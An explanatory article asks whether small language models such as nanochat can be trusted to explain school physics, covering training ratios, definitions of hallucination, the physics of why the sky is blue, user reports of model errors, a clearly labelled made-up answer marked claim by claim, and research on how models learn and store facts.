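# Can small language models be trusted to explain physics?

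## Small models, brief training and what counts as a hallucination

A small language model is a program that writes text in reply to text and is compact enough to run on a laptop or a phone. Developers measure a model's size by counting its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. A workable upper limit for "small" is about 4 billion parameters, though this is only a convention. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building such models into a mobile app, sets the limit at 3 billion but includes Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini, which has 3.8 billion, among its examples. Small models already ship on ordinary devices. Apple (2025), for instance, gives app developers direct access to its on-device language model.

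Suppose a pupil on a train with no signal asks a language model on their phone why summer is warmer than winter. It answers in four clear sentences, with a cause, an effect and a friendly comparison. A teacher could tell whether the answer is right, but the pupil can judge only how well it is explained, and wants to know whether that is a reason to believe it. There are some grounds for concern, because *Less Is More* describes small models that return data in a valid format but with the wrong values.

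Physics is a good subject for testing this because most school physics is settled, so a checker can mark a statement true or false with little dispute. Its explanations are also causal chains, so one reversed word ("away from" for "towards") can make an otherwise correct answer false.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a typical model has a vocabulary of some tens of thousands of them. As Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, sets out, the probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

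p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x_t is the token in position t, and the bar means "given". The program writes by choosing a probable token, appending it, and running again on the longer text, without consulting a reference book.

In pretraining, the first stage, the training program feeds the model a very large body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave it 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The model learns facts in the same way as grammar, since predicting text well often requires background knowledge.

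Nanochat is a chatbot that Andrej Karpathy released in October 2025 and that anyone can train for about $100. *NanoChat Speedrun Model* (2025), the record of one user's training run, includes some sentences that the model completed at the end of pretraining. It correctly completed "The chemical symbol of gold is" with "Au", but it completed "If yesterday was Friday, then tomorrow will be" with "Friday, and so on", which also reads smoothly but is wrong.

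After pretraining, a model continues a text but does not necessarily answer it. Hanada notes that it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations, a step called chat training or supervised fine-tuning. The datasets are small compared with those used in pretraining. In the blog entry *nanochat*, Willison (2025) counts 568,000 examples in an intermediate stage of Karpathy's recipe and 21,400 in the final one. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored answers more likely.

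### Few parameters, little training

"Small model" is often a euphemism for a weak model. This usage confuses having few parameters with being trained on little text for the model's size, but a model can have either property without the other. The number of training tokens per parameter roughly measures how long a model has trained relative to its size.

The smaller nanochat model has both properties. According to *NanoChat Speedrun Model*, it has 560,988,160 parameters and was trained on 11,219,763,200 tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Karpathy chose this ratio deliberately, and his instructions in *nanochat* (2025) are to multiply the number of parameters by 20 to get the number of tokens. A larger version, with 1.9 billion parameters and 38 billion tokens, has the same ratio and costs about $800 to train.

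The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter matches that of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022 that the research group Epoch AI lists at 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla's developers asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more text. They found, in Hanada's summary, that the two should grow at the same rate. Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size that had used the same computing power on a quarter of the text. Training at this ratio makes good use of a fixed amount of computing, but a model that stops there could still learn a good deal from more text.

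A company that wants its model on millions of phones has reason to train a small model for longer, because it pays for training once, while every extra parameter takes up memory on every phone. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (MNN Team, 2026) describes how engineers at Alibaba tried a range of sizes on an iPad and chose 300 million parameters, the largest candidate that stayed under 300 megabytes of peak memory and still produced 200 tokens a second. They then pretrained the model on about 4.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly ten weeks on 32 processors, compared with about four hours on eight for Karpathy's quick run.

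Others have gone much further. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* (2026) announced a 350-million-parameter model pretrained on 28 trillion tokens. At the other end of the current range, *MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained at Meta on 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
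| nanochat, smaller model | 561 million | 11.2 billion | 20 | *NanoChat Speedrun Model* |
| nanochat, larger model | 1.9 billion | 38 billion | 20 | Karpathy |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | Epoch AI |
| MobileLLM-R2 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 trillion | 480 | Zhao and colleagues |
| MNN-Pocket-0.3B | 300 million | 4.1 trillion | about 13,700 | the MNN Team |
| LFM2.5-350M | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 | Liquid AI |

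The smaller nanochat has more parameters than either of the two phone models at the bottom of the table, but Alibaba's model was trained on about 365 times as much text, and Liquid AI's on about 2,500 times as much. Because nanochat's training was so short, its mistakes are weak evidence about small models in general. The ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't show how large a model is or how much text it was trained on. Chinchilla and nanochat both have a ratio of 20, though Chinchilla has 125 times the parameters and was trained on 125 times the text.

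Tokens per parameter also doesn't measure what the text contained. The MNN Team maintains that below a billion parameters, better data and better training schedules matter much more than additional tokens. The Meta model gives that view some support. Zhao and colleagues trained it on roughly a thirtieth of the text used for Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller Chinese model, but chose the mixture with great care, and it outperformed models of up to 7.3 billion parameters on several tests of mathematics and programming. Those tests don't show whether careful selection does as much for a model's store of physical facts.

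A very long training run also doesn't improve every ability equally. Liquid AI trained its previous 350-million-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. It trained the new one on 28 trillion and added large-scale reinforcement learning. The score on one test of following instructions rose from 18 to 41. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions on which blind guessing would earn 25%, the score rose from 27.6% to 30.6%. Because the company made both changes at once, it's unclear how much of either gain came from the extra text. Liquid AI recommends the new model for extracting data and operating other software, but advises against using it for mathematics.

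"nanochat" without a date could mean any of several models. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter belongs to the original release. Wang (2026) describes a later version that aims for about 10.5, or 8 in the quick run.

### What counts as a hallucination

A model hallucinates when it generates a fluent, plausible statement that is false or made up. When Willison gave a copy of nanochat the prompt "Tell me about dogs", it generated the claim that it was a veterinary doctor who had worked with more than 1,000 dogs.

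*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers working on summarisation then applied it to anything the original document did not support, even if it was true. Later still, it came to cover factual errors. To unite these uses, Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who uses the word should first name a reference, meaning whatever counts as the truth for the task, such as a document, a database or the real world. They then split the answer into separate claims and check each against the reference. The answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Claims that the reference cannot settle count as unknown.

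This criterion is useful for explanations because it forces the checker to look at each link of the causal chain. But an answer with one false claim out of nine gets the same verdict as an answer with nine, so the number of false claims is also worth recording.

A model's explanation can fall short of a textbook in different ways. The correct answer to the pupil's question about summer is that the northern half of the Earth leans towards the Sun in June, so sunlight strikes it more steeply and the days are longer. If a model writes that the northern half leans *away from* the Sun in June and that sunlight therefore strikes it more steeply, that is a hallucination in the full sense. The model has the cause backwards, even though its sentence has the structure and usual vocabulary of the correct explanation.

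A calculation error is different from a knowledge error. At 50 degrees north, the noon Sun at midsummer stands 90 − 50 + 23.4 = 63.4 degrees above the horizon. If a model sets up this sum correctly but writes 53.4, its explanation is still sound, and anyone with a calculator can find the mistake. Published error rates do not always separate the two kinds of error. *HalluScope* (2026), which deals with models that read images as well as text, adopts a scheme that classes them as two types of hallucination.

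Some false claims repeat misconceptions that people already hold. Many adults believe that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun (it is nearest in early January), and they have written this online. A model that repeats the claim has reproduced its training text faithfully. Judged against physics, though, the claim is as false as the backwards tilt, and a marker should count it as false. The marker should also record it separately, because the remedy may differ. More training on the same sort of text could as easily reinforce a popular error as remove it. Teachers also know to listen for popular errors, but not for ones a model has newly invented.

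Simplifications are harder to classify. "The Earth goes round the Sun in a circle" is fine for a nine-year-old but false by a strict standard, since the distance varies by a little under 2% either side of its average. Liu and colleagues insist on naming the reference, which helps here because the sentence agrees with a primary-school syllabus and conflicts with an astronomy text. A fair working test is whether the child will later have to add to the statement or reverse it. The child will need to correct the circle only slightly, but will have to abandon "We are closer to the Sun in summer" entirely.

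Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for a narrower definition of hallucination that covers only errors stated without any sign of doubt, because such errors give the reader no cue to check. Under this definition, "I'm not sure, but perhaps the Earth is closer" would be wrong but not a hallucination. They examined 91 conference papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said that their own work had done so. A reported hallucination rate can therefore include or exclude hedged mistakes. Whether a mistake is hedged matters considerably to a pupil. But since a false claim is false with or without a warning, it seems better to treat hedging as part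 of trust than as part of the definition of hallucination.

### What trust could mean

A model might deserve trust because it is right on average. Test scores measure this, and a school would want to know it before choosing a model, but an average is a poor guide to whether a single reply is right. Hanada cites results for GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, which got about 4% of a set of factual questions right. On the 1% of questions where it assigned its own answers the highest probability, it got about 63% right. A person who reads only the answer does not see those probabilities.

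The pupil on the train only wants to know whether the model is right on this question, but one correct reply does not quite establish that. Kim and colleagues put each question to models in up to 30 different wordings and found errors that disappeared under some of them, although the rewording added no information. They call such an error a semantic illusion and reserve "confabulation" for a confident error that no rewording corrects. About ten paraphrases were enough to tell the two apart fairly reliably. If a model explains summer correctly to one pupil but wrongly to a classmate who words the question differently, the model is hard to trust on the seasons.

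Trust could also mean that a model is wrong only when it gives warning. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives every answer in the same assured tone, while the second marks 40 answers as uncertain, including all 30 of its mistakes. A pupil can rely on the second model's other 60 answers but can't tell which of the first model's answers are right. A model with a low average score can therefore meet this standard if its warnings cover its mistakes, and a model with a high average can fail it. The relevant terms here are calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and abstention, which is declining to answer.

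## A small chatbot asked why the sky is blue

Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, published nanochat as open-source software. It covers every step from raw text to a chat window in a web browser, in about 8,300 lines of code. Karpathy's earlier project, nanoGPT, stopped at pretraining. Nanochat is meant for teaching and will be the final project of LLM101n, a course in development at Eureka Labs.

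To train the smaller model, a user rents a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 processors for about $24 an hour and starts a single script. Karpathy's example run took 3 hours and 51 minutes and cost about $92, or roughly $100. Karpathy also put the larger, $800 model on a public website for people who only wanted to talk to a finished model. That version took about 33 hours to train.

Press reports and users have often confused the two models. Hackaday's *nanochat lets you build your own hackable llm* (2025) reported that the $100 model had 1.9 billion parameters, which is the larger model's count. ObjectGraph's *Training Your Own ChatGPT on DGX Spark* made the same mistake, although the model its writer then trained had 560 million. Readers who find a strange answer attributed to nanochat therefore often can't tell whether it came from the $100 model or the $800 model.

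In the README of *nanochat*, Karpathy suggests questions for the model: "Ask it why the sky is blue. Or why it's green." He also suggests asking it who you are, "to see a hallucination". He compares talking to the $100 model to talking to a kindergartener, and warns that even the $800 model makes a lot of mistakes and that models of this size "hallucinate a ton". NVIDIA also uses the blue sky as a sample question in its instructions for training the smaller model on one of its desktop computers, and tells users to expect mistakes, hallucinations and the occasional silly answer.

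The project now trains a better model for less money. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, reported a run that took about 3 hours, cost $73 and produced a model that slightly outscored GPT-2 on an average of 22 tests. The original $100 model had fallen short of GPT-2, which Karpathy estimates cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. In March 2026 a switch to different training text cut the record on the project's leaderboard from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or about $48. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* gives a later record of 1.65 hours, also at $48, though at $24 an hour that would be closer to $40. These times are not quite comparable with the original 3 hours and 51 minutes, because the leaderboard counts only pretraining and the older figure covers the whole process.

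Models at this level have 24 to 26 layers, compared with 20 in the first $100 model. NVIDIA puts the 24-layer model at about 1 billion parameters, while *nanochat-d24* (2026), an adaptation of the code for a single gaming graphics card, reports 1.38 billion. The README still suggests asking why the sky is blue, and a sentence left over from the October version compares the quick model to a kindergartener.

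A budget of $1,000 can also train a larger model than it used to. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model inspired by nanochat with twice the parameters of Karpathy's $800 version. Vergnes trained it on 65 billion tokens, or about 17 per parameter, so its training was still brief.

### Why the sky is blue

Sunlight contains all the visible colours, from violet, with a wavelength of about 400 nanometres (billionths of a metre), to red, at about 700. It reaches the ground through air, which is almost entirely nitrogen and oxygen molecules. Each molecule is about 0.3 nanometres across, less than a thousandth of the light's wavelength.

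A light wave is a rapidly alternating electric field. A molecule is so small that the field is practically the same all the way across it at any moment, and the field pushes the molecule's electrons back and forth in time with the wave. Oscillating charges give off light, so the molecule takes a little energy out of the sunbeam and sends it off in other directions at the same wavelength. Physicists call this Rayleigh scattering, after Lord Rayleigh, who worked out the theory in 1871.

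The amount of scattering depends strongly on colour. The field that an oscillating charge sends out is proportional to the charge's acceleration, and for a swing of a given width the acceleration grows with the square of the frequency f. Brightness is proportional to the square of the field, so it grows with the fourth power of the frequency. A wave's frequency is inversely proportional to its wavelength λ, which gives

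I ∝ f⁴ ∝ 1/λ⁴

where I is the intensity of the scattered light. The width of the swing barely changes from one visible colour to another, because the electrons in nitrogen and oxygen respond most strongly far off in the ultraviolet.

Air scatters blue light at 450 nanometres (700/450)⁴, or about 5.9, times as strongly as red light at 700 nanometres. Someone who looks at a clear sky, away from the Sun, sees only light that the air has scattered towards them, and blue dominates it. The Moon has no air to scatter sunlight, so its sky is black even in the daytime.

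The sky looks blue even though, by the same formula, air scatters violet light at 400 nanometres about 1.6 times as strongly as blue. This is partly because sunlight contains less violet than blue and the eye is much less sensitive to violet. The eye also judges colour by comparing signals from three kinds of light-sensitive cell. Skylight contains some of every colour, and the mixture produces about the same signals as blue light with white added.

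Sunsets are red for the same reason the sky is blue. When the Sun is overhead, clean air lets through about 80% of its light at 450 nanometres and 96% at 700 nanometres. When the Sun is on the horizon, its light crosses roughly 38 times as much air, and each equal amount of air removes the same share of the remaining light. About a fifth of the red light gets through (0.96³⁸ ≈ 0.21), but only about one part in 5,000 of the blue (0.80³⁸ ≈ 0.0002). The air has scattered the blue light out of the beam, so the remaining direct light is orange and red, and it colours any clouds or haze it falls on.

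A correct answer for a child doesn't need this arithmetic. "Air bounces blue light around more than red light, so blue reaches you from all over the sky" is fine. A more detailed answer has to get the comparison between blue and red right. Blue light has a shorter wavelength than red and scatters more, and a sunset looks red because red is what's left after the blue has scattered away.

### What users got

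A user called AnonHP took up Karpathy's suggestion in late 2025 and described the result on the discussion forum Hacker News, in a thread that the website frontpage reproduces. AnonHP asked why the sky is blue and then why it turns orange at sunrise and sunset. The model got some things right but, in AnonHP's words, "seemed to me to mix up words" and gave conflicting answers. AnonHP didn't post the answers, so others can't check which statements conflicted. The $800 model probably produced them, since the thread linked to Karpathy's public website, but AnonHP didn't record the version.

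AnonHP also posted the model's next replies. When told that the conversation had been a total waste of time and that it was making things up, the model said it had been making mistakes and needed to correct them, but it didn't name or correct any. That reply opened with a pupil's complaint, "this hasn't even helped me understand anything I was supposed to be learning", so the model was still writing in the pupil's voice. When AnonHP asked who had taught it, it said that the teacher wasn't to blame and then that the teachers didn't know their subject. The exchange is poor evidence that the model could recognise its errors about the sky, because a model can agree with an angry user without knowing any physics.

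A milder challenge had no effect on another copy. Silberstein trained a nanochat and published five complete conversations with it in *Hello model!*. In one, the model recommended samgyeopsal, which is pork belly, as a pizza topping and described it as Korean barbecue sauce. Silberstein asked "Are you sure?" and the model replied that it was glad to have provided more information. Silberstein rephrased the question to make clear that it was about the facts, and got the same reply word for word.

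Some bad answers are confidently wrong, but others express doubt about a question that has a clear answer. A user on Hacker News who had trained the $100 version asked it how many legs a dog has. It replied that dog enthusiasts had debated the matter for centuries and that there was no one right answer.

These models also get plenty right. Silberstein's copy correctly named the capital of France and counted the letters r in "strawberry". ObjectGraph's copy listed all eight planets in order from the Sun, and continued a sentence about the chemical symbol of gold by describing a soft, malleable metal that resists corrosion. A model can get a list of planets or properties right item by item, but to explain why the sky is blue, it also has to connect the facts correctly.

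### One answer, claim by claim

The answer below is a made-up example, not the output of a nanochat model. It contains several kinds of error in a few lines to show readers how to mark them.

> The sky is blue because of Rayleigh scattering. Sunlight contains all the colours of the rainbow. Molecules in the air absorb the blue light and then glow with it. Blue light scatters more than red light because it has a longer wavelength. Oceans cover most of the Earth, and the sky gets much of its colour from them. The atmosphere also shields us from ultraviolet rays. The exact shade depends on many factors.

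It has seven sentences but nine claims, because two of the sentences contain a pair of claims that a marker can judge separately.

| Claim | Mark |
|---|---|
| Rayleigh scattering makes the sky blue | True |
| Sunlight contains all the colours of the rainbow | True |
| Air molecules absorb blue light and then glow with it | False |
| Blue light scatters more than red light | True |
| Blue light has a longer wavelength than red light | False |
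| Oceans cover most of the Earth | True |
| The sky gets much of its colour from the oceans | False |
| The atmosphere shields us from ultraviolet rays | Irrelevant (though true) |
| The exact shade depends on many factors | Vague |

Four of the nine claims are true and relevant, and three are false, which makes the answer a hallucination. The true claims name the process, describe the light, state the result and add a fact about geography. The false ones cover most of what the question asked, including how the scattering happens, why it favours blue and where else the colour comes from. A pupil who memorised the answer would know the name of the right process but misunderstand how it works.

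"The exact shade depends on many factors" is hard to fault because it is so vague. Humidity, dust and the height of the Sun all affect the colour of the sky, and an answer that named one of them and its effect would have contained a claim worth marking. If a marker counts only false claims, a model can improve its score by filling its answers with vague sentences.

### Kinds of error

The chatbot correctly named Rayleigh scattering, but its claim that molecules absorb blue light and then glow describes fluorescence. In fluorescence, a molecule holds the absorbed energy briefly and usually gives it off at a longer wavelength, whereas in Rayleigh scattering the wavelength stays the same. Nitrogen and oxygen hardly absorb visible light at all. If fluorescence made the sky blue, the colour would depend on which wavelengths the gases absorbed, and the fourth-power rule wouldn't apply. Some teachers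 loosely describe scattering as "absorbing and re-emitting", and a generous marker might accept that phrase, but "then glow with it" describes a different process. The error is easy to miss because anyone who recognises the words "Rayleigh scattering" has already seen what they expected to see. The samgyeopsal answer made a similar error by giving a false meaning for a real Korean word.

The only error in the chatbot's sentence is the word "longer" in "because it has a longer wavelength", which should be "shorter". A reader who knows the 1/λ⁴ rule can catch the mistake, because a longer wavelength would make blue light scatter less, not more. A pupil who doesn't know the rule has no way to check the word. A marker who looks only for key terms would miss the mistake too, since "blue", "red", "scatters" and "wavelength" are all there.

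The sentence about the oceans draws a false conclusion from a fact. Oceans cover most of the Earth and look blue, but the sky over the middle of the Sahara is blue too. The misconception is popular, so a model could have picked it up from its training text. Silberstein's transcripts contain a real example of a false step from a true fact, in arithmetic. Asked how many items there would be to eat after buying 5 croissants and 2 macarons, the model correctly added them to get 7. It then wrote "Therefore", divided the 7 items by 5 croissants and added 2 macarons. The result was calculated correctly (7 ÷ 5 + 2 = 3.4) but had nothing to do with the question.

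Some errors only show up when a marker compares two answers. Suppose the pupil then asks about sunsets, and the model replies that evening light passes through more air and that air scatters red light most strongly. The model is right about the extra air, but its claim about red light is false and contradicts its earlier claim that blue light scatters more than red. Each answer sounds reasonable on its own because it matches the colour in the question. AnonHP may have run into a conflict like this, though without the original answers that is only a guess. The sunset question is a good test because one rule has to explain both colours. If the model changes the rule when the colour changes, the correct statement in its first answer is weaker evidence that it can explain the physics than it seemed.

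Karpathy also suggested asking why the sky is green, which tests whether a model will accept a false premise. A good reply would point out that a clear daytime sky isn't green, and might add that the sky can look greenish before a severe thunderstorm. A poor reply would explain that molecules in the air scatter green light, which lies in the middle of the spectrum. Both claims are true, since air scatters every colour to some extent, but the reply accepts the false premise that the sky is green.

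The blue and green questions are most informative together. A model that has memorised a paragraph about Rayleigh scattering may explain the blue sky correctly, then repeat the paragraph for the green one with a single word changed. Its first answer would still be correct, but it would be weak evidence that the model could handle an unfamiliar question about the sky. Another model might reject the green sky but still get the wavelengths the wrong way round, because noticing a false premise and knowing the mechanism are separate abilities.

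### How little a few conversations establish

AnonHP's report shows that a nanochat model can contradict itself about the sky within two questions, if AnonHP judged the answers correctly. It provides very little evidence of how often this happens, because with one bad conversation out of one, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of bad conversations runs from 2.5% to 100%. Silberstein's five conversations don't give a much more precise estimate. Two of them, about croissants and pizza toppings, contain plain mistakes, which gives an interval from about 5% to 85%.

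Even those wide intervals are valid only if the conversations are a fair sample, which they probably aren't. People tend to post funny or surprisingly good answers and leave out the dull ones. *nanochat*, Willison's blog entry on the day of the release, linked to a single conversation and called it "almost coherent", but a reader can't tell how typical it was. Karpathy built and tested the models, so his warning about "a ton" of mistakes is better evidence that they are common, though it doesn't give a rate.

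Asking the same question again can also produce a different answer. The program usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. Silberstein found the pizza answer so odd that Silberstein planned to ask again at a lower temperature. Success also varies between similar questions. The model that got the croissant question wrong solved a problem about three people's ages in a fresh conversation, and Silberstein suspected it might have gotten the croissant question right too if that had come first.

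Two copies trained with the same recipe can also differ. The user who asked about the dog's legs got worse test results than Karpathy and wondered whether the random starting values were the cause. One copy completed "If yesterday was Friday, then tomorrow will be" with "Friday, and so on". ObjectGraph's copy, which had the same number of parameters and about the same amount of training text, completed it with "Saturday". Both were wrong, since the correct answer is Sunday, but a list of one copy's mistakes wouldn't have predicted the other's.

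To estimate how often a model wrongly explains why the sky is blue, a tester would have to fix the model version and sampling temperature, decide in advance what counts as an error, and keep every answer. If about half the answers were wrong, the tester would need roughly 385 answers to estimate the error rate to within 5 percentage points either way. That rate would apply only to one question and one model. Estimating a rate for school physics in general would also require a broad sample of questions.

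## Why fluent wording is learned before correct physics

In the made-up answer about the blue sky, a single wrong word, "longer" instead of "shorter", spoiled the explanation of why blue light scatters more. Mistakes like this are likely after brief pretraining because training lowers the average prediction error over all the tokens in a text, and the word that makes the physics right or wrong is just one of them.

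### What the loss rewards

The average in question is the loss, the mean of the penalties −log p over the training text:

L = −(1/T) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

Here T is the number of tokens, and the loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The formula has no term for truth. Learning a correct statement lowers the loss only because the statement appears in the training text, and learning a popular falsehood lowers it for the same reason.

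Suppose a 30-token training sentence explains that blue light scatters more than red because its wavelength is shorter. Early in training, the model gives "shorter" a probability of 0.5 and "longer" nearly all the rest, so the penalty on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. If the model later gives "shorter" a probability of 0.99, the penalty falls to 0.01. Averaged over the sentence, this drop of 0.68 nats is only 0.023 per token, but a model that picks words according to these probabilities would go from getting the physics wrong about half the time to about once in a hundred.

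Suppose instead that the model raises the probability it gives each of the other 29 tokens from 0.2 to 0.4. That lowers the loss by 0.69 nats per token, or about 20 nats in total, which is 29 times the reduction from learning the correct wavelength. The sentence would read more smoothly, but the wavelength would still be wrong half the time.

A model also gets far more practice with fluent wording than with physics. Almost every English sentence shows word order and agreement, but very few mention the wavelength of light. If one sentence in a million explained the blue sky, learning to predict "shorter" in those sentences would lower the loss over the whole text by about 0.023 millionths of a nat per token.

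A long training run may still teach a model facts that a short one misses, because once the model predicts grammar about as well as it can, most further reductions in loss come from knowing things. The average loss alone won't show whether this has happened. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that it includes phrases like "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", which contain no useful fact. To measure knowledge, they add up the loss on only the tokens that state the fact. In the blue sky example, this is the loss on "shorter".

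### Fluency takes few parameters

*TinyStories* (2023) showed how small a fluent model can be. At the time, models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English. The project had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands, and trained much smaller models on them. Those with fewer than 10 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as the smaller nanochat model, wrote stories several paragraphs long with almost perfect grammar.

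Children's stories contain few outside facts to get wrong, so they are a good test of fluency without knowledge. But these stories used a tiny vocabulary, so the result doesn't show how many parameters a model needs to write fluent scientific prose.

### When facts appear

More recent work follows single models through training. *LensLapse* (2026) presents a tool for viewing a model's predictions at successive stages and applies it to Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters whose developers saved many intermediate versions. The model first completed a line of code correctly at step 1,000 of 143,000, idioms at step 2,000, and grammatical agreement at step 3,000. "Tokyo" became its top prediction for completing "The capital of Japan is the city of" only at step 8,000, and it did not correctly complete another factual prompt, whose answer was "Washington", until step 32,000. Midway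 through training, the model also gave substantial probability to "the" after the Japan prompt, apparently because the word is so common.

A Pythia step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the model had trained on roughly 17 billion tokens before it reliably preferred "Tokyo". The smaller nanochat model trains on 11.2 billion tokens in its entire pretraining, but it has eight times as many parameters as Pythia-70M and probably learns facts from less text. Silberstein's copy correctly named the capital of France. A handful of prompts on one model is also weak evidence for a general timetable.

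In a broader test, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 small tasks in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned copying first, then simple changes such as capitalizing a word, then word forms such as "run" to "running", and then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. They learned harder tasks and most combinations of tasks last. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was much less consistent when Liu and colleagues defined success relative to each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

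An explanation also combines skills, but the study is weak evidence that a model would learn to explain late. The combinations it tested were mechanical, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters, and in 22 of 76 cases the combined task appeared before at least one of its parts. The saved versions were also about 20 billion tokens apart. Nanochat's whole pretraining run would fit between two of them, so the study can't show the order in which a model learns things in so short a run.

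Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, offer a reason for the delay. They trained a model with about 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, a university, an employer and three other attributes. The model quickly learned how common each value was overall, so it could write an ordinary biography but couldn't match people to their universities. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, and this plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. The model began to learn facts about individuals only after the plateau.

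During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that link a person's name to the attribute it has to predict. Attention is the part of the model that lets it use earlier words to make a prediction. To test whether developing these patterns caused the delay, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model using attention patterns from one that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared.

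Their model also began to hallucinate as soon as it could recall facts about people in its training text. Before then, its predictions about a person followed the general mix of values. Afterward, it made overconfident predictions about people who were not in that text, although it was less confident about them than about those who were. If physics works similarly, a model that has just begun to get explanations right may also become more confident in its wrong ones.

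Knowing whether blue light has a shorter wavelength than red requires a comparison, and models also learn comparisons in stages. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identifies three phases and shows in controlled experiments that the mix of training text determines which appear and when. The same phases appeared in models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. Statistics of the text make models more likely to use rules of thumb. A model using one might compare some pairs of colours correctly and others incorrectly, with no difference in wording to show which were wrong.

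### How much a model can store

More training makes up for a model's small size only up to a point. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian models, tracked grammar and factual knowledge separately and found that they developed quite differently. On 1,000 four-option factual questions, the model with 1.5 billion parameters finished at 51.6%, the one with 3.2 billion at 61.4% and the one with 6 billion at 65.0%. The smallest models stayed far below these scores despite training on an extreme amount of text for their size.

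Allen-Zhu and Li tried to measure the limit on how much a model can store in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. They generated biographies of up to 10 million invented people and chose nearly every attribute at random. Each person's attributes amounted to about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. From each model's loss on the tokens that stated these facts, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters reached a limit of about 2 bits per parameter, but only when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training; with 100 appearances, the limit was about 1 bit per parameter.

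The training text contained only these facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Starting every useful passage with a label, much like a web address, reduced that loss to a factor of 2. With 1,000 exposures, junk did far less damage even without labels. Compressing a finished model can also reduce its capacity. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 made almost no difference, but using 4 bits, as developers often do for phones, reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

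Later estimates of how much a model can memorise vary with the data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of random tokens, which have no patterns and can be predicted only by memorising them. As the researchers added strings, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the experiment to random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier work.

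These figures imply the following ceilings for the smaller nanochat.

| Estimate | What the models stored | Bits per parameter | Ceiling for the smaller nanochat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 2.02 billion bits (252 megabytes) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Invented biographies | 2 | 1.12 billion bits (140 megabytes) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Invented biographies | 1 | 561 million bits (70 megabytes) |
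| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 440 million bits (55 megabytes) |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A model that can store at most 1.12 billion bits could hold 8% of that figure. In practice it would hold less, because ordinary web text contains a lot of junk and repeats many facts too rarely. If the model saw each fact 100 times, in training data with seven parts junk to one part useful text, its limit would fall to about 28 million bits, or 3.5 megabytes.

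Even that leaves ample room to store an explanation of why the sky is blue. Choosing between "shorter" and "longer" takes one bit, and a whole paragraph of explanation takes perhaps a thousand. So lack of space can't explain the mistake by itself, though the explanation has to compete for space with everything else in the training text.

How often a model sees a fact during training could be a tighter constraint. To come up 1,000 times in 11.2 billion tokens, a fact has to appear once every 11.2 million tokens, or on about one web page in 11,000 if a page averages 1,000 tokens. The explanation for the blue sky may well appear that often, but many other topics in school physics probably don't.

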